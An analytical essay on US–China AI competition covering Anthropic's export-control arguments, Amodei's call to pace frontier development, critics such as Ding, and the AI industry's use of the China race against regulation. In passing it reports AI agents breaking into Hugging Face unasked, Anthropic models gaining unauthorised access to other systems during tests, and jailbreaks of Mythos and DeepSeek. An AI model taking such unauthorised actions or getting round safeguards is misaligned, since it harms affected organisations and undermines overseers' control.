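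The claim that the safeguards worked held up less well. According to ITPro's *Anthropic just launched Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic said that outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a general way around the safeguards. Three days after the launch, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to block access by all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. In response, Anthropic switched off both models for everyone (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

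RANE's *Anthropic Export Controls Chill U.S. AI Industry* (2026) says the order reportedly came after Amazon reported a jailbreak that gave access to Mythos 5, which made the White House worry about China. If so, Amazon's report deserves far more weight than the AWS advertisement, because Amazon stood to lose business by making it. According to MeriTalk, the government lifted the order 18 days later, after Anthropic agreed to strengthen its safeguards.

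Critics had focused on the April warning, but Anthropic had at least as much to gain from saying in June that its model was now safe, because that allowed it to start selling. Problems with the June statement emerged within days.

### What the tests leave open about China

*Project Glasswing* also named China among the states behind cyberattacks and argued that hacking abilities like those of Mythos made it more important for America and its allies to keep "a decisive lead in AI technology". Anthropic later used Mythos in its wider argument about China.

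The AI Security Institute, Mozilla and Epoch AI examined what the model can do to software. Their results do not depend on whether China wanted such a model or how close a Chinese company was to building one. Judging what China would have done with Mythos requires evidence about Chinese intentions, how soon Chinese companies could have matched it, and what Chinese hackers already achieve without it.

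The tests do support giving defenders a head start. If Mozilla can repair Firefox before attackers have a comparable model, its users are safer from hackers in China and elsewhere. But a few months to fix software is a much smaller advantage than a decisive lead over China in AI, and no test of Mythos could provide the evidence needed to justify seeking one.

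## Anthropic's 2026 papers on China, where both kinds of claim meet

Five weeks after it announced Mythos, Anthropic published *2028* (2026), which explains why it wanted the United States to stay ahead of China. The paper describes two possible futures and recommends policies that would bring about one of them. Four months later, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had become so dangerous that the whole industry should slow down. The May paper is mainly a race claim and the September essay mainly a risk warning, but Amodei connects the two by arguing that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead.

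### Two versions of 2028

Anthropic expects "transformative AI", which it pictures as a country of geniuses in a data centre, to arrive by 2028. In the scenario it hopes for, the United States has tightened export controls and disrupted Chinese "distillation attacks", in which companies use fake accounts to collect the output of American models and train their own models on it. American models are 12–24 months ahead of Chinese ones, China has nothing comparable until 2029 or 2030, and democracies use the time to set the rules for AI. In the scenario it fears, Chinese models are only a few months behind, the Chinese state puts them to use faster than America does, and Huawei and Alibaba run cheap data centres across much of the world.

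The first argument against a Chinese lead is about repression. Authoritarian governments have always needed people to watch and punish other people, and AI could do that work instead. Anthropic adds that the Chinese military already uses DeepSeek's models to coordinate unmanned vehicles. If a Chinese lab had built a model like Mythos before an American lab did, the Communist Party would have had it first.

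The rest of the argument is about chips. Anthropic grants that China has excellent researchers, cheap energy and plenty of data, but says it has too few advanced chips. It argues that more chips allow more experiments, which lead to better algorithms, so an advantage in computing power should grow into a lasting lead in AI. The company therefore wants the government to stop chip smuggling, block Chinese access to banned chips in foreign data centres, punish distillation and promote American AI abroad.

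Anthropic objects to the word "race" because it suggests a finish line. But the company also describes the contest as "in large part a race for compute", calls 2026 a probable "breakaway opportunity" and hopes to "lock in" a lead, so a reader in Beijing could reasonably conclude that it is describing a race.

### Slowing down by the size of the lead

Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within 6–12 months. He still thought a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones.

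In January, Amodei had held that slowing down was fundamentally impossible because autocracies would carry on regardless, according to Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*. But he now proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on limits on how fast they develop AI, and that governments try to coordinate with China. Anthropic immediately committed to letting such evaluators in.

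His argument about China has three steps, which Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, quotes and disputes:

1. AI is now dangerous enough that its developers should slow down.
2. A Chinese lead would be a grave danger. Chinese projects would run the risk of losing control of AI, and if they avoided that, they could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with drones.
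3. Democracies can therefore slow down only by the size of their lead, or Chinese projects will pull ahead.

The conclusion needs two further premises: that China would not slow down if America did, and that each month of slowing shortens America's lead by a month. The second looks doubtful on Anthropic's own account. If Chinese laboratories keep up by copying American models, a slower America gives them less to copy. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) make this point in *How to pace the US frontier* and add that there would also be less to steal. As an invented example, if America is eight months ahead and halves its speed while China continues at full speed, China catches up in 16 months. If having less to copy slows China by a quarter, catching up takes 32 months.

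Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, thinks America can spare some of its lead because its real advantage is in chips. Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times China's computing power for AI. A leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally good. It could then match the Chinese laboratory's pace with under a third of its own computing power and use the rest for safety, security or serving customers. Parrack acknowledges that this might not work if export controls failed or if China pooled its chips and America could not.

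Amodei's rule also conflicts with how much time he wants. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, but in May Anthropic said the American lead was "at least several months". Under his rule, democracies could take the full year or two only if they first widened the lead to the 12–24 months that Anthropic hopes export controls will bring.

That is one reason he believes controls would reduce racing, although they are aimed at a rival. Like Aschenbrenner, he wants a longer lead so that American companies have room to be careful. Anthropic also argues that companies rush out new models and governments hesitate to regulate them when competitors are level, and that safety talks with China go best when America is well ahead. Unlike most calls to race, export controls slow the other side without requiring American companies to hurry. In January Amodei wrote that China was several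 years behind in making advanced chips in quantity, and that the critical period for building powerful AI would probably fall within those years (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026). If he is right, the controls would not have to work for long.

Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, accepts that much of the danger is real but rejects Amodei's rule. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than any American lead would last, so a deal with China is probably unavoidable. Lifland would pause first, partly to show China that America is serious, and would resume competing only if negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race. The pause would test whether China would slow down too, whereas Amodei's rule rests on an assumed answer to that question.

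### Which premises come with evidence

| Premise | Support offered | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| America has far more computing power | Huawei's 2026 chips will have 4% of the processing power of Nvidia's, falling to 2% in 2027 | Data |
| Chinese models are less safe | A DeepSeek model obeyed 94% of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, against 8% for American models | Data |
| Chinese laboratories keep up through banned chips and distillation | A prosecution over $2.5 billion of servers, press reports, statements by AI companies | Citations |
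| The Communist Party uses AI for repression | Documented surveillance in Xinjiang | Citations |
| AI agents already do dangerous things unasked | An investigation of the Hugging Face attack | Citation |
| Armies can use new AI abilities within weeks | A discussion of the war in Ukraine | Citation |
| Transformative AI will exist by 2028 | Past trends, but no probability | Mostly asserted |
| Tighter controls could secure a lead of 12–24 months | No calculation | Asserted |
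| China will cooperate more if it is far behind | None | Asserted |
| A Chinese lead would allow military domination | Drones, as an example | Asserted |

The premise about chips also has support outside Anthropic. CSIS's *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership* quotes a vice-president of Tencent's cloud business, who in May 2025 called the shortage of computing resources the most severe problem. The whole rule depends on what a lead would allow its holder to do, and the evidence on that question is the weakest.

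The safety figures are real measurements from a US government body, but they cover misuse, meaning how readily a model helps someone with bad intentions, and do not measure how likely its developers are to lose control of it. On loss of control, Anthropic notes that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations. But the incident that alarmed Amodei happened at an American company, and he acknowledged less severe incidents at Anthropic. Parrack reports that OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about misbehaving agents. This record makes it hard to accept Amodei's claim that American companies are "carefully preventing" such risks, which Shultz calls patently untrue.

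The premise that AI is dangerous has broader support. Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July warning that their employers might be close to automating AI research. The signatories know the technology and work for competing companies, though many presumably talk to each other and read the same research. They asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI down, so their letter supports Amodei's warning but not his limit.

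### Seven assumptions

Two weeks after the May paper came out, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, compared it to religious dogma. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of Ding's newsletter, lists seven assumptions that Ding considers unfounded:

1. Transformative AI is two years away, so only what governments do before then will count.
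2. Economies and armies will adopt it almost immediately.
3. If Chinese models are nearly as good as American ones, China will make better use of them.
4. There are only two possible futures.
5. The Communist Party would have had first access to a Chinese Mythos.
6. Chinese laboratories depend on large-scale distillation.
7. A close race discourages companies from being responsible.

Ding rejects some of these claims more firmly than others. Ding grants that the one about Mythos has "some validity", because Chinese rules may require companies to report software flaws to the government. Ding's main response to the distillation claim is that Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle accusations that it had pirated books, which is embarrassing but doesn't show that Chinese companies are innocent. Against the claim about close races, Ding cites the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, in which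 more competitors sometimes make the outcome safer. But that result concerns the number of competitors rather than the size of the leader's advantage, so it bears only indirectly on Anthropic's claim.

In January 2025 Amodei wrote that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would arrive in 2026–2027. Ding asks why Anthropic now speaks of 2028, and says that people in the field have been promising since at least 2017 that AGI is two years away.

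Whether the date moved depends on how one reads Anthropic's description of 2028 as the year "when we expect transformative AI systems to have arrived". If it means the systems will exist when the year begins, the old forecast stands. If they could arrive as late as December 2028, the deadline moved a year later, and it was only about four months closer when the second document appeared than when the first did, nearly 16 months earlier. Attaching a probability to the forecast would have removed the ambiguity. Ding's general complaint is weaker, because the people who were wrong in 2017 were not necessarily the people making the forecast now.

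The date matters because the case for export controls depends on it. If AI changes the balance of power within two years, China has little time to build its own chip industry. If that change takes a decade or more, as Ding expects, China may have its own chips by the time they matter most, in which case America will have lost its leverage.

**Military adoption.** Anthropic writes that a government can deploy a new ability to target weapons, find software flaws or coordinate drones "in weeks, not years". Ding found that the source cited for this is about the current pace of weapons development in Ukraine, and thinks people have exaggerated AI's role in drones there. Ding's research found that electricity took decades to transform armies, mostly through communications, transport and logistics. Even a small software project can need a lot of adjustment. Three OpenAI engineers who built a product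 entirely with AI-written code spent every Friday for a while cleaning up bad output.

Of Anthropic's three examples, drones need factories, crews and spare parts, while finding software flaws needs little more than a model and people who can use it. Mozilla's experience with Mythos showed that a capable organisation can find such flaws within weeks. By June, Anthropic reportedly had about half a dozen engineers working on offensive hacking inside the National Security Agency, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. So "weeks" is plausible for hacking, but the evidence does not support it for drones, which Amodei later used as his example of military domination.

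**Only two futures.** Ding objects that China could keep pace in AI without spreading dictatorship around the world, just as the internet spread without making China democratic. AI also does not divide neatly into two national systems. For example, the American company Perplexity offers its subscribers a Chinese model.

Other futures are missing too. Critics of Aschenbrenner's plan had already pointed out that America could lose control of its own AI, that its government could use a long lead to repress people at home, and that China could attack before the lead became permanent. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that Beijing might move against Taiwan for that reason. The two countries could also agree that both will slow down, as in Lifland's plan. Leaving these futures out makes the choice look easier than it is, because a reader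 who dislikes the second scenario has only one alternative.

Ding goes too far in suggesting that Anthropic ignores contrary arguments. Anthropic answers two of them, though its answers may be wrong. One is that controls will push China to develop its own chips, and the other is that they will force Chinese researchers to become more inventive.

### Does Ding underrate fast progress?

One of Ding's readers admired the book these objections draw on but replied that Ding had not taken seriously the prospect of massive improvement in a short time. Ding concedes only, in one sentence, that AI could differ from earlier technologies if it speeds up its own development. The reader's reply is stronger now, because time horizons have grown rapidly and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that models usually matched or beat skilled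 people on METR's coding and optimisation tasks. Ding could not have known this in May, but the joke about AGI always being two years away is less convincing now.

These results are weaker evidence about adoption, which was the stronger part of Ding's case. A model can master a task long before a ministry buys the model, trains people to use it and changes the ministry's procedures. Faster progress may widen the gap between what models can do and what institutions do with them, unless AI also takes over the work of adoption. Ding has some stake in this question, having built an academic reputation on research into the slow spread of technology, but that research covers more than ten earlier technologies and anyone can check it.

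If AI progress is fast but adoption is slow, the warning about losing control of AI becomes more urgent, because control could be lost inside a laboratory before any army has adopted the technology. But the claim that a short Chinese lead would bring military domination becomes less plausible.

### What it means to lead

Bauschard agrees that America cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks what Amodei means by a lead. One country could have the best model while the other has more robots, more factories or wider use of AI in daily life. An advantage in hacking matters if the other side cannot detect or repair the damage, but a slightly higher test score might not matter. Anthropic partly recognises this by naming four fronts (the best models, adoption at home, sales abroad and political stability) and conceding that China could win on adoption with somewhat weaker models. A 12–24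 month lead in models alone would therefore not guarantee the outcome Anthropic wants.

Even when comparing only models, months are an unreliable measure of a lead. If the length of task that AI can handle doubles every 3.6 months, a country 12 months ahead has models that can do tasks about ten times as long as its rival's, and a country 24 months ahead, about 100 times as long. When the doubling time was seven months, the same leads would have meant about three and eleven times. The same number of months therefore represents a larger gap in capability as progress speeds up, though nobody knows how large a gap would allow one country to dominate another. The size of the lead also depends on whether one compares models on sale or those companies keep to themselves.

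Amodei's rule needs a single number for the lead, because the size of the lead determines how much caution the rule allows. The same government could justify slowing by a few months, by several years or not at all, depending on how it measures the lead. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that Anthropic was warning in July that Chinese companies were rapidly closing the gap through distillation. If that was right, the permitted slowdown was already shrinking.

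### What would change the authors' minds

Amodei has publicly changed his mind about risk and named the events that persuaded him. In November he went a little further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), where he explained why he thought AI could be built safely and added that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". He did not say what evidence would change his mind, but critics can at least hold him to the promise.

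Neither he nor Anthropic offers anything similar on China. The argument about chips is particularly hard to test. Anthropic calls export controls "incredibly successful", and when Chinese models are close behind, it blames smuggling and distillation. Any gap would then support the controls, because a wide one would show that they work and a narrow one that they need tightening. The argument could be right, but testing it requires a prediction that could fail. Anthropic could say, for example, how far behind it expects Chinese laboratories to be a year after the government closes the main loopholes, and agree to reconsider if they are closer than that.

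Evidence about China's intentions could also affect how much democracies can slow down. If outside inspectors confirmed that China had limited its largest training runs, democracies might be able to slow down by more than the size of their lead. Amodei supports talks with China while keeping export controls in place, so he would probably say this depends on verification. He could say now what verification he would accept.

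Beijing's first official reply was hostile. The essay had asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China". China's commerce ministry called it "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", according to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. One Chinese commentator complained that Amodei wanted China both to cooperate and to stay behind. The ministry would have opposed export controls however politely he had asked for them, so its anger is weak evidence that he made China less willing to slow down. The commentator's complaint is harder to dismiss. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) wants America to use trade pressure but also thinks China will never accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place.

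### What Anthropic gains and loses

Export controls would hurt Anthropic's Chinese competitors, as Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out in Stan's report. A crackdown on distillation would protect Anthropic's main product. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had reason to impress investors. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's concern may be genuine but notes that his company was winning the AI race when he proposed slowing it. A general slowdown could help the leading company stay ahead, and Amodei promised that pacing would not sacrifice "commercial advantage". Karpf adds in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share sale.

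Some of Anthropic's choices have cost it money. In September 2025 it stopped serving majority Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world, the only leading AI company to do so, according to Senate testimony by its representative Chhabra (2025). Stricter regulation could cost it much more. In June, the government's order led it to switch off its two best models. In November it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one. But 14 days is far less than the 60–90 days Amodei wants the law to require, and Anthropic's shares rose about 8% on the news, according to Parekh's *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (2026). One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it suggests that investors did not see the delay as a great sacrifice.

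Parekh (2026) recounts in *‘All Together Now’ in AI* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly backed the September essay. They compete with Anthropic and had no wish to help it, though all of them might welcome a break from expensive competition. Jensen Huang disagreed with slowing down, and his company, Nvidia, sells the chips that both a slowdown and export controls would affect.

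Anthropic would have much the same commercial reasons to want controls on China whether or not a Chinese lead threatened the world, so its warning adds little evidence that one would. Its admission that its own agents have misbehaved deserves more weight, because it risks alarming customers and regulators.

### A measure that outsiders could check

In late November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a shared way to measure how capable AI models are becoming. Each company would publish its models' pretraining loss and promise not to pass agreed limits until it had reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on 4 December by publishing the company's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

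Pretraining is the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. The loss measures how badly it predicts. If a model gives the correct next token a probability p, its loss on that token is −ln p, and researchers average this over a large body of text. Raising e to the power of that average gives the "perplexity". A model that always gave the correct token a 25% chance would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options, while a better model that always gave it a 50% chance would have a perplexity of 2.

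Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so a company could stay within the limit and still build a much more capable model. Losses are also comparable between companies only if they test their models on the same text.

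Pachocki said that publishing these figures gave competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood, as quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Anthropic published its own figures only after OpenAI did, but those figures let outsiders check claims about the pace of progress that they previously had to take on trust.

Kaplan's paper also complicates the case for chip controls. In May Anthropic wrote that most gains in AI had historically come from using more computing power. Kaplan writes that better algorithms have dominated in recent years, although computing power remains perhaps the most important resource for research. Both statements can be true, since researchers need chips to discover algorithms. But a rival can copy an algorithm or work it out independently, so a lead that depends on algorithms is harder to protect with export controls.

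The same measure could make the American lead easier to check. Many Chinese companies let anyone download their models, and when they release the version from before reinforcement learning, outsiders can calculate its loss. If American companies tested their own models on the same text and published the dates, readers could see how many months separate the two countries on this measure. Anthropic says that Chinese companies are starting to keep their best models private, so the comparison may become harder to make.

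## Losing to China as an argument against regulating AI

Anthropic uses the race with China to argue for tighter export controls, but much of the American technology industry uses it to argue against regulation at home. These companies argue that regulation slows them down while China will not slow down, so every new rule helps China. Since 2018, companies and their allies have used this argument against antitrust law, safety testing, state legislation, a voluntary review of new models and limits on facial recognition.

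### From facial recognition to copyright

In 2018 senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg about Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. He called Chinese technology companies "a real strategic and competitive threat", according to Transformer, and argued that the United States would "fall behind Chinese competitors" if it held back work on technologies like facial recognition. Two years earlier he had jogged around Tiananmen Square while courting the Chinese government. Meredith Whittaker, a former Google employee who co-founded the AI Now Institute, called the industry's China argument "a really convenient narrative" because it makes accountability look like a way to lose.

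The American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, then used the argument against antitrust law. One of its advertisements, reproduced in *Silicon Valley’s Human Shields*, warned that "China will get stronger and America will get weaker". By 2025 the group had turned to AI, and its head said that a patchwork of state laws would "give China an opportunity to surge ahead".

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill mainly because it singled out models by size and cost rather than by how people used them, so the veto is weak evidence that the China argument worked.

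OpenAI's March 2025 submission on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times, including in every proposal. Transformer found that OpenAI cited the race with China as a reason to build data centres faster, use more AI in government and loosen copyright limits on training data. Two months later, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. The ban's supporters warned that America would otherwise lose to China, as Abiri (2025) recounts in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. The argument failed in the Senate, which voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

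### Money in the midterms

In August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched Leading the Future, a super PAC, which is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it gives none of the money to candidates. It raised over $100 million to support "pro-AI" candidates and oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reported that, in practice, such groups wanted to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who proposed them.

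Their best-known target was Alex Bores, who had written an AI safety bill in New York's state assembly and was running for Congress. Leading the Future and Public First, a rival network that favours regulation, spent $50.7 million in the 2026 primaries, including $21.3 million supporting or opposing Bores, who lost in June. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises these figures from The Intercept. They combine both sides' spending, so they don't show how much the industry spent against him.

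*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that by October the groups were changing tactics as they faced a backlash from both parties. Only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future had also routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, which a watchdog alleges broke disclosure rules. Voters cannot take a funder's interests into account if they do not know who is paying for the message.

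Most Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost in November, as Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Public First, which has its own interest because it received $20 million from Anthropic, called the results a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation. Many things decide an election, though, so the results are weak evidence of what voters think of the race with China.

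### The president's two answers

On 21 May 2026 President Trump was about to sign an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. The order would have let developers ask the government whether a new model counted as a "covered frontier model". If it did, the developer could have shared it before release so that officials and "trusted partners" could spend up to 90 days finding and fixing security flaws. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, point out that the draft made participation voluntary and expressly ruled out mandatory licensing.

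The White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," Trump said, adding that he did not want to get in the way of that lead. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI and crypto czar, had called him that morning and reportedly told him that a voluntary review could become a licensing system, slow American companies and give China the lead. Zuckerberg and Elon Musk had also spoken to Trump since the previous evening, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026), though it is unclear what either asked for.

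People close to the decision gave other reasons. One told Axios that Trump "just hates regulation" and that the order was "just something doomers wanted". Some of Nextgov's sources said that several chief executives could not attend the signing (*White House postpones signing of AI executive order*, 2026), but Fortune (2026) reported that invited executives were already travelling to Washington.

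Twelve days later Trump signed a version with a review of up to a month, according to the Associated Press's *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (2026). China's position cannot have changed much in that time. If Trump dropped the first order because of the race with China, the second must have been less of a threat to America's lead. The shorter review might explain this, but it was unclear at the time how much the two texts differed.

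Trump gave a similar answer in September, the day after Amodei proposed that the industry slow down. He blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen", and suggested that winning would help to deal with the risks, according to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). Some of those things had already happened, as Anthropic had disclosed four days earlier. In four incidents, its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests, as Chen (2026) notes in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*. Those models were American, and a bigger lead over China would not have prevented the incidents.

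### What Ó hÉigeartaigh and his co-authors found

The fullest account of this history is *When the chips are down*, a 2026 study by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim. Liu presented much of it in the Transformer article that describes Zuckerberg's testimony and OpenAI's submission. As evidence, the article presents public statements, advertisements, contracts and donations in chronological order, along with the views of China specialists.

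The main finding is that the race story persisted while the policies it was used to support changed. After 2017, technology companies used it to argue against regulation, and defence contractors used it to seek military spending. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion, and Scale AI won one worth $249 million. The Biden administration used the story to justify keeping advanced chips from China. The Trump administration has used it to justify deregulation and exporting American technology.

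A history built from examples can show that companies repeatedly invoked China when they wanted something, but not how often they used other arguments or whether they would have won the contracts anyway. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) partly addresses these limits by analysing a fixed set of Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024. Industry witnesses often invoked competition between nations, and several senators then took up the link between lightly regulated AI and American values. One witness instead warned against regulation on the grounds that it would mean copying China.

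Hashim and Liu, who wrote the study, both have ties to Coefficient Giving, a foundation concerned with global catastrophic risks. It is the main funder of Transformer, which Hashim edits, and it also supports the centre where Liu works. Many of the foundation's grantees want AI safety rules, so it suits them if the main argument against such rules looks self-serving. In the account's favour, Liu also criticises the thinking behind Biden's chip controls and names CSET and RAND, which the same foundation funded, among the organisations that shaped that thinking.

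Ó hÉigeartaigh had also taken a side before the study appeared. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), quoted by Rendall and colleagues, he wrote that the story of a race with China to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He accepts that AI could at some point let a leader keep its advantage indefinitely, according to the passages in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*. The fiction, in his view, is that China is already racing for that lasting advantage. Chinese state media do boast about ordinary competition in AI. Liu and Widder (2026; a different Liu) found in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged* that the state news agency Xinhua had celebrated DeepSeek's 2025 model for putting China in the lead.

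### One premise, opposite remedies

The reaction to DeepSeek shows that the claim of a race with China does little by itself to settle which policy to adopt. David Sacks said the model proved Trump right to scrap Biden's AI order. A US House committee noted that DeepSeek had used Nvidia chips and asked whether restricted ones were reaching China. Other officials wanted more energy and more data centres. Xinhua concluded that export controls could not hold China back.

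The same thing happens in disputes about chips. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, told a hearing that China's demand for American chips was dangerous because America needed "a decisive lead" and could not let Beijing dominate AI, according to the think tank AEI. Nvidia replies to such arguments that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". Phenomenal World (2025) describes how the administration's priority moved from guarding American chips towards exporting a whole package of chips, data storage and models.

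If the risk of losing to China can be used to argue for both banning and selling the same chip, something else must determine which policy a speaker favors. In many cases, that choice appears to depend on what the speaker sells.

| Speaker | What the speaker sells or does | Remedy for the race | Does the speaker gain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Edge Project | Campaigns with Meta's money | No antitrust action, fewer state AI laws | Its funder does |
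| Andreessen Horowitz | Invests in technology companies | Defeat SB 1047 | Yes |
| OpenAI | Sells AI models | More data centres, government customers, looser copyright | Yes |
| Palantir and Scale AI | Sell AI services to the military | A larger Pentagon budget for AI | Yes |
| Nvidia | Sells chips | Fewer limits on chip exports | Yes |
| Anthropic | Sells AI models | Keep advanced chips from China | Yes |
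| Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI | Sold AI services to the military | No Manhattan Project for AGI | Probably not |
| Scott Bessent, treasury secretary | Holds public office | Review new models before release | No product to sell |

When a claim about losing to China matches the speaker's own interests, an outsider can test it by asking whether the speaker would want the same thing if China were not part of the argument. Facebook would have resisted limits on facial recognition even if China had never built an AI system, and Nvidia would want to sell its chips in any large market. In such cases the speaker's position depends little on the race claim, so hearing it from that speaker should hardly change anyone's estimate of the threat.

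Another test is whether the speaker would accept a remedy that addresses the same threat at their own expense. If American developers need copyrighted books to keep up with Chinese developers, Congress could let them use the books but require them to pay the writers a fixed fee. A company that cared only about the race would accept that, so one that resists probably also wants the books for free.

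Sacks opposes safety rules because they might help China, yet he favours selling China chips. For him, winning means that "the world runs on the American technology stack", so he would rather have Chinese AI depend on American chips than push China to make its own. This makes sense if AGI is far away and the goal is market share. But then delaying a new model by a few weeks should not matter much either, which weakens his case against safety reviews.

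A match between someone's beliefs and interests does not prove bad faith or show that their remedy is wrong. Someone may found a company to provide the army with better software because they already thought the army needed it. Chen's article in the state-run Global Times quotes a Chinese scholar who warns that AI governance must not lock in existing technological advantages, which could be good advice even though it suits Beijing.

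Speakers whose advice runs against their interests provide a better check. Wang accepted that America was in an "AI War" but opposed a Manhattan Project that might well have paid his company. Bessent has written that the real threat to AI safety is letting another country set the global standard, yet he reportedly wanted the May order signed. Both take the race seriously, so this check does not refute the race claim. Their positions are evidence that someone can believe in the race and still support safety reviews or oppose a crash programme.

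Musk is harder to classify. He publicly agreed with Amodei's call to slow down, which would restrain his own company, but a slowdown can also help a company that is behind. Trump does not sell AI models, but his inauguration fund took $1 million each from Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and others. These are too few cases to tell how often people follow their interests.

### What safety rules would cost

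Scott Alexander's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published on Astral Codex Ten, tries to estimate how much safety rules would add to the cost of developing AI. Alexander looked at bills in California and New York that require the largest companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, and test whether their models could help to cause mass casualties. Two nonprofits that do similar testing, METR and Apollo Research, have combined budgets of perhaps $20 million a year. Alexander allowed $25 million for a company to do the same work and guessed that training GPT-6 would cost at least $25 billion, so testing would add 0.1% to the training cost. People at AI companies told him that complexity, staff and delay would bring the figure to about 1%. He added another 1% for the next round of rules.

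Alexander also assumed that America had ten times China's computing power, which gave it a lead of one to two years. Adding 2% to the cost of training would reduce that advantage to about 9.8 times. If each doubling of computing power adds the same amount of time, the loss is log(10 ÷ 9.8) ÷ log(10), or 0.9% of the lead, which is between three and six days. If he had underestimated the cost tenfold, and ten such rules each added 10%, training would cost twice as much and America would lose about four to seven months.

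The least reliable number is the cost of training, which companies rarely disclose. Testing that costs $25 million is 1% of a $2.5 billion training run but 10% of a $250 million one. Alexander also wants safety rules, so a low estimate helps his case. The 1% figure is more credible because it came from people in the industry, who would have reason to exaggerate the burden. However, he does not name them.

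The best argument against regulation concerns its delays and breadth rather than the price of tests. American Global Strategies (2026), a consultancy, argues that economic and military power increasingly rest on AI and that overregulation is one of America's main obstacles. Frazier and Rozenshtein support the May order but concede that a company that waits 90 days ships later than one that doesn't. They also cite an objection that new models could overwhelm the reviewers, since companies had recently released six in three months.

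The faster AI improves, the more a delay in release matters. If the length of task that models can do doubles every 3.6 months, customers who get each model 90 days late will have one that handles tasks only 57% as long as the newest model can. Anthropic put America's lead over China at "at least several months" in May, so a 90-day wait could use up much of the lead in the models available to the public. However, the developer could keep using the model for research during the review, and the government would have early access to it. The delay would mainly affect other customers and have a smaller effect on who builds the next model first.

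Rules on the users of AI could do more harm. Alexander cites Colorado's 2024 law, which requires schools, hospitals and businesses that use AI in decisions to check every year for possible discrimination. Small organisations might give up on AI altogether. He thinks China's best chance lies in applying AI widely, so heavy rules on users could lose America an important advantage. The industry's complaint about a patchwork of state laws is stronger against rules like these than against a safety test for a few giant companies.

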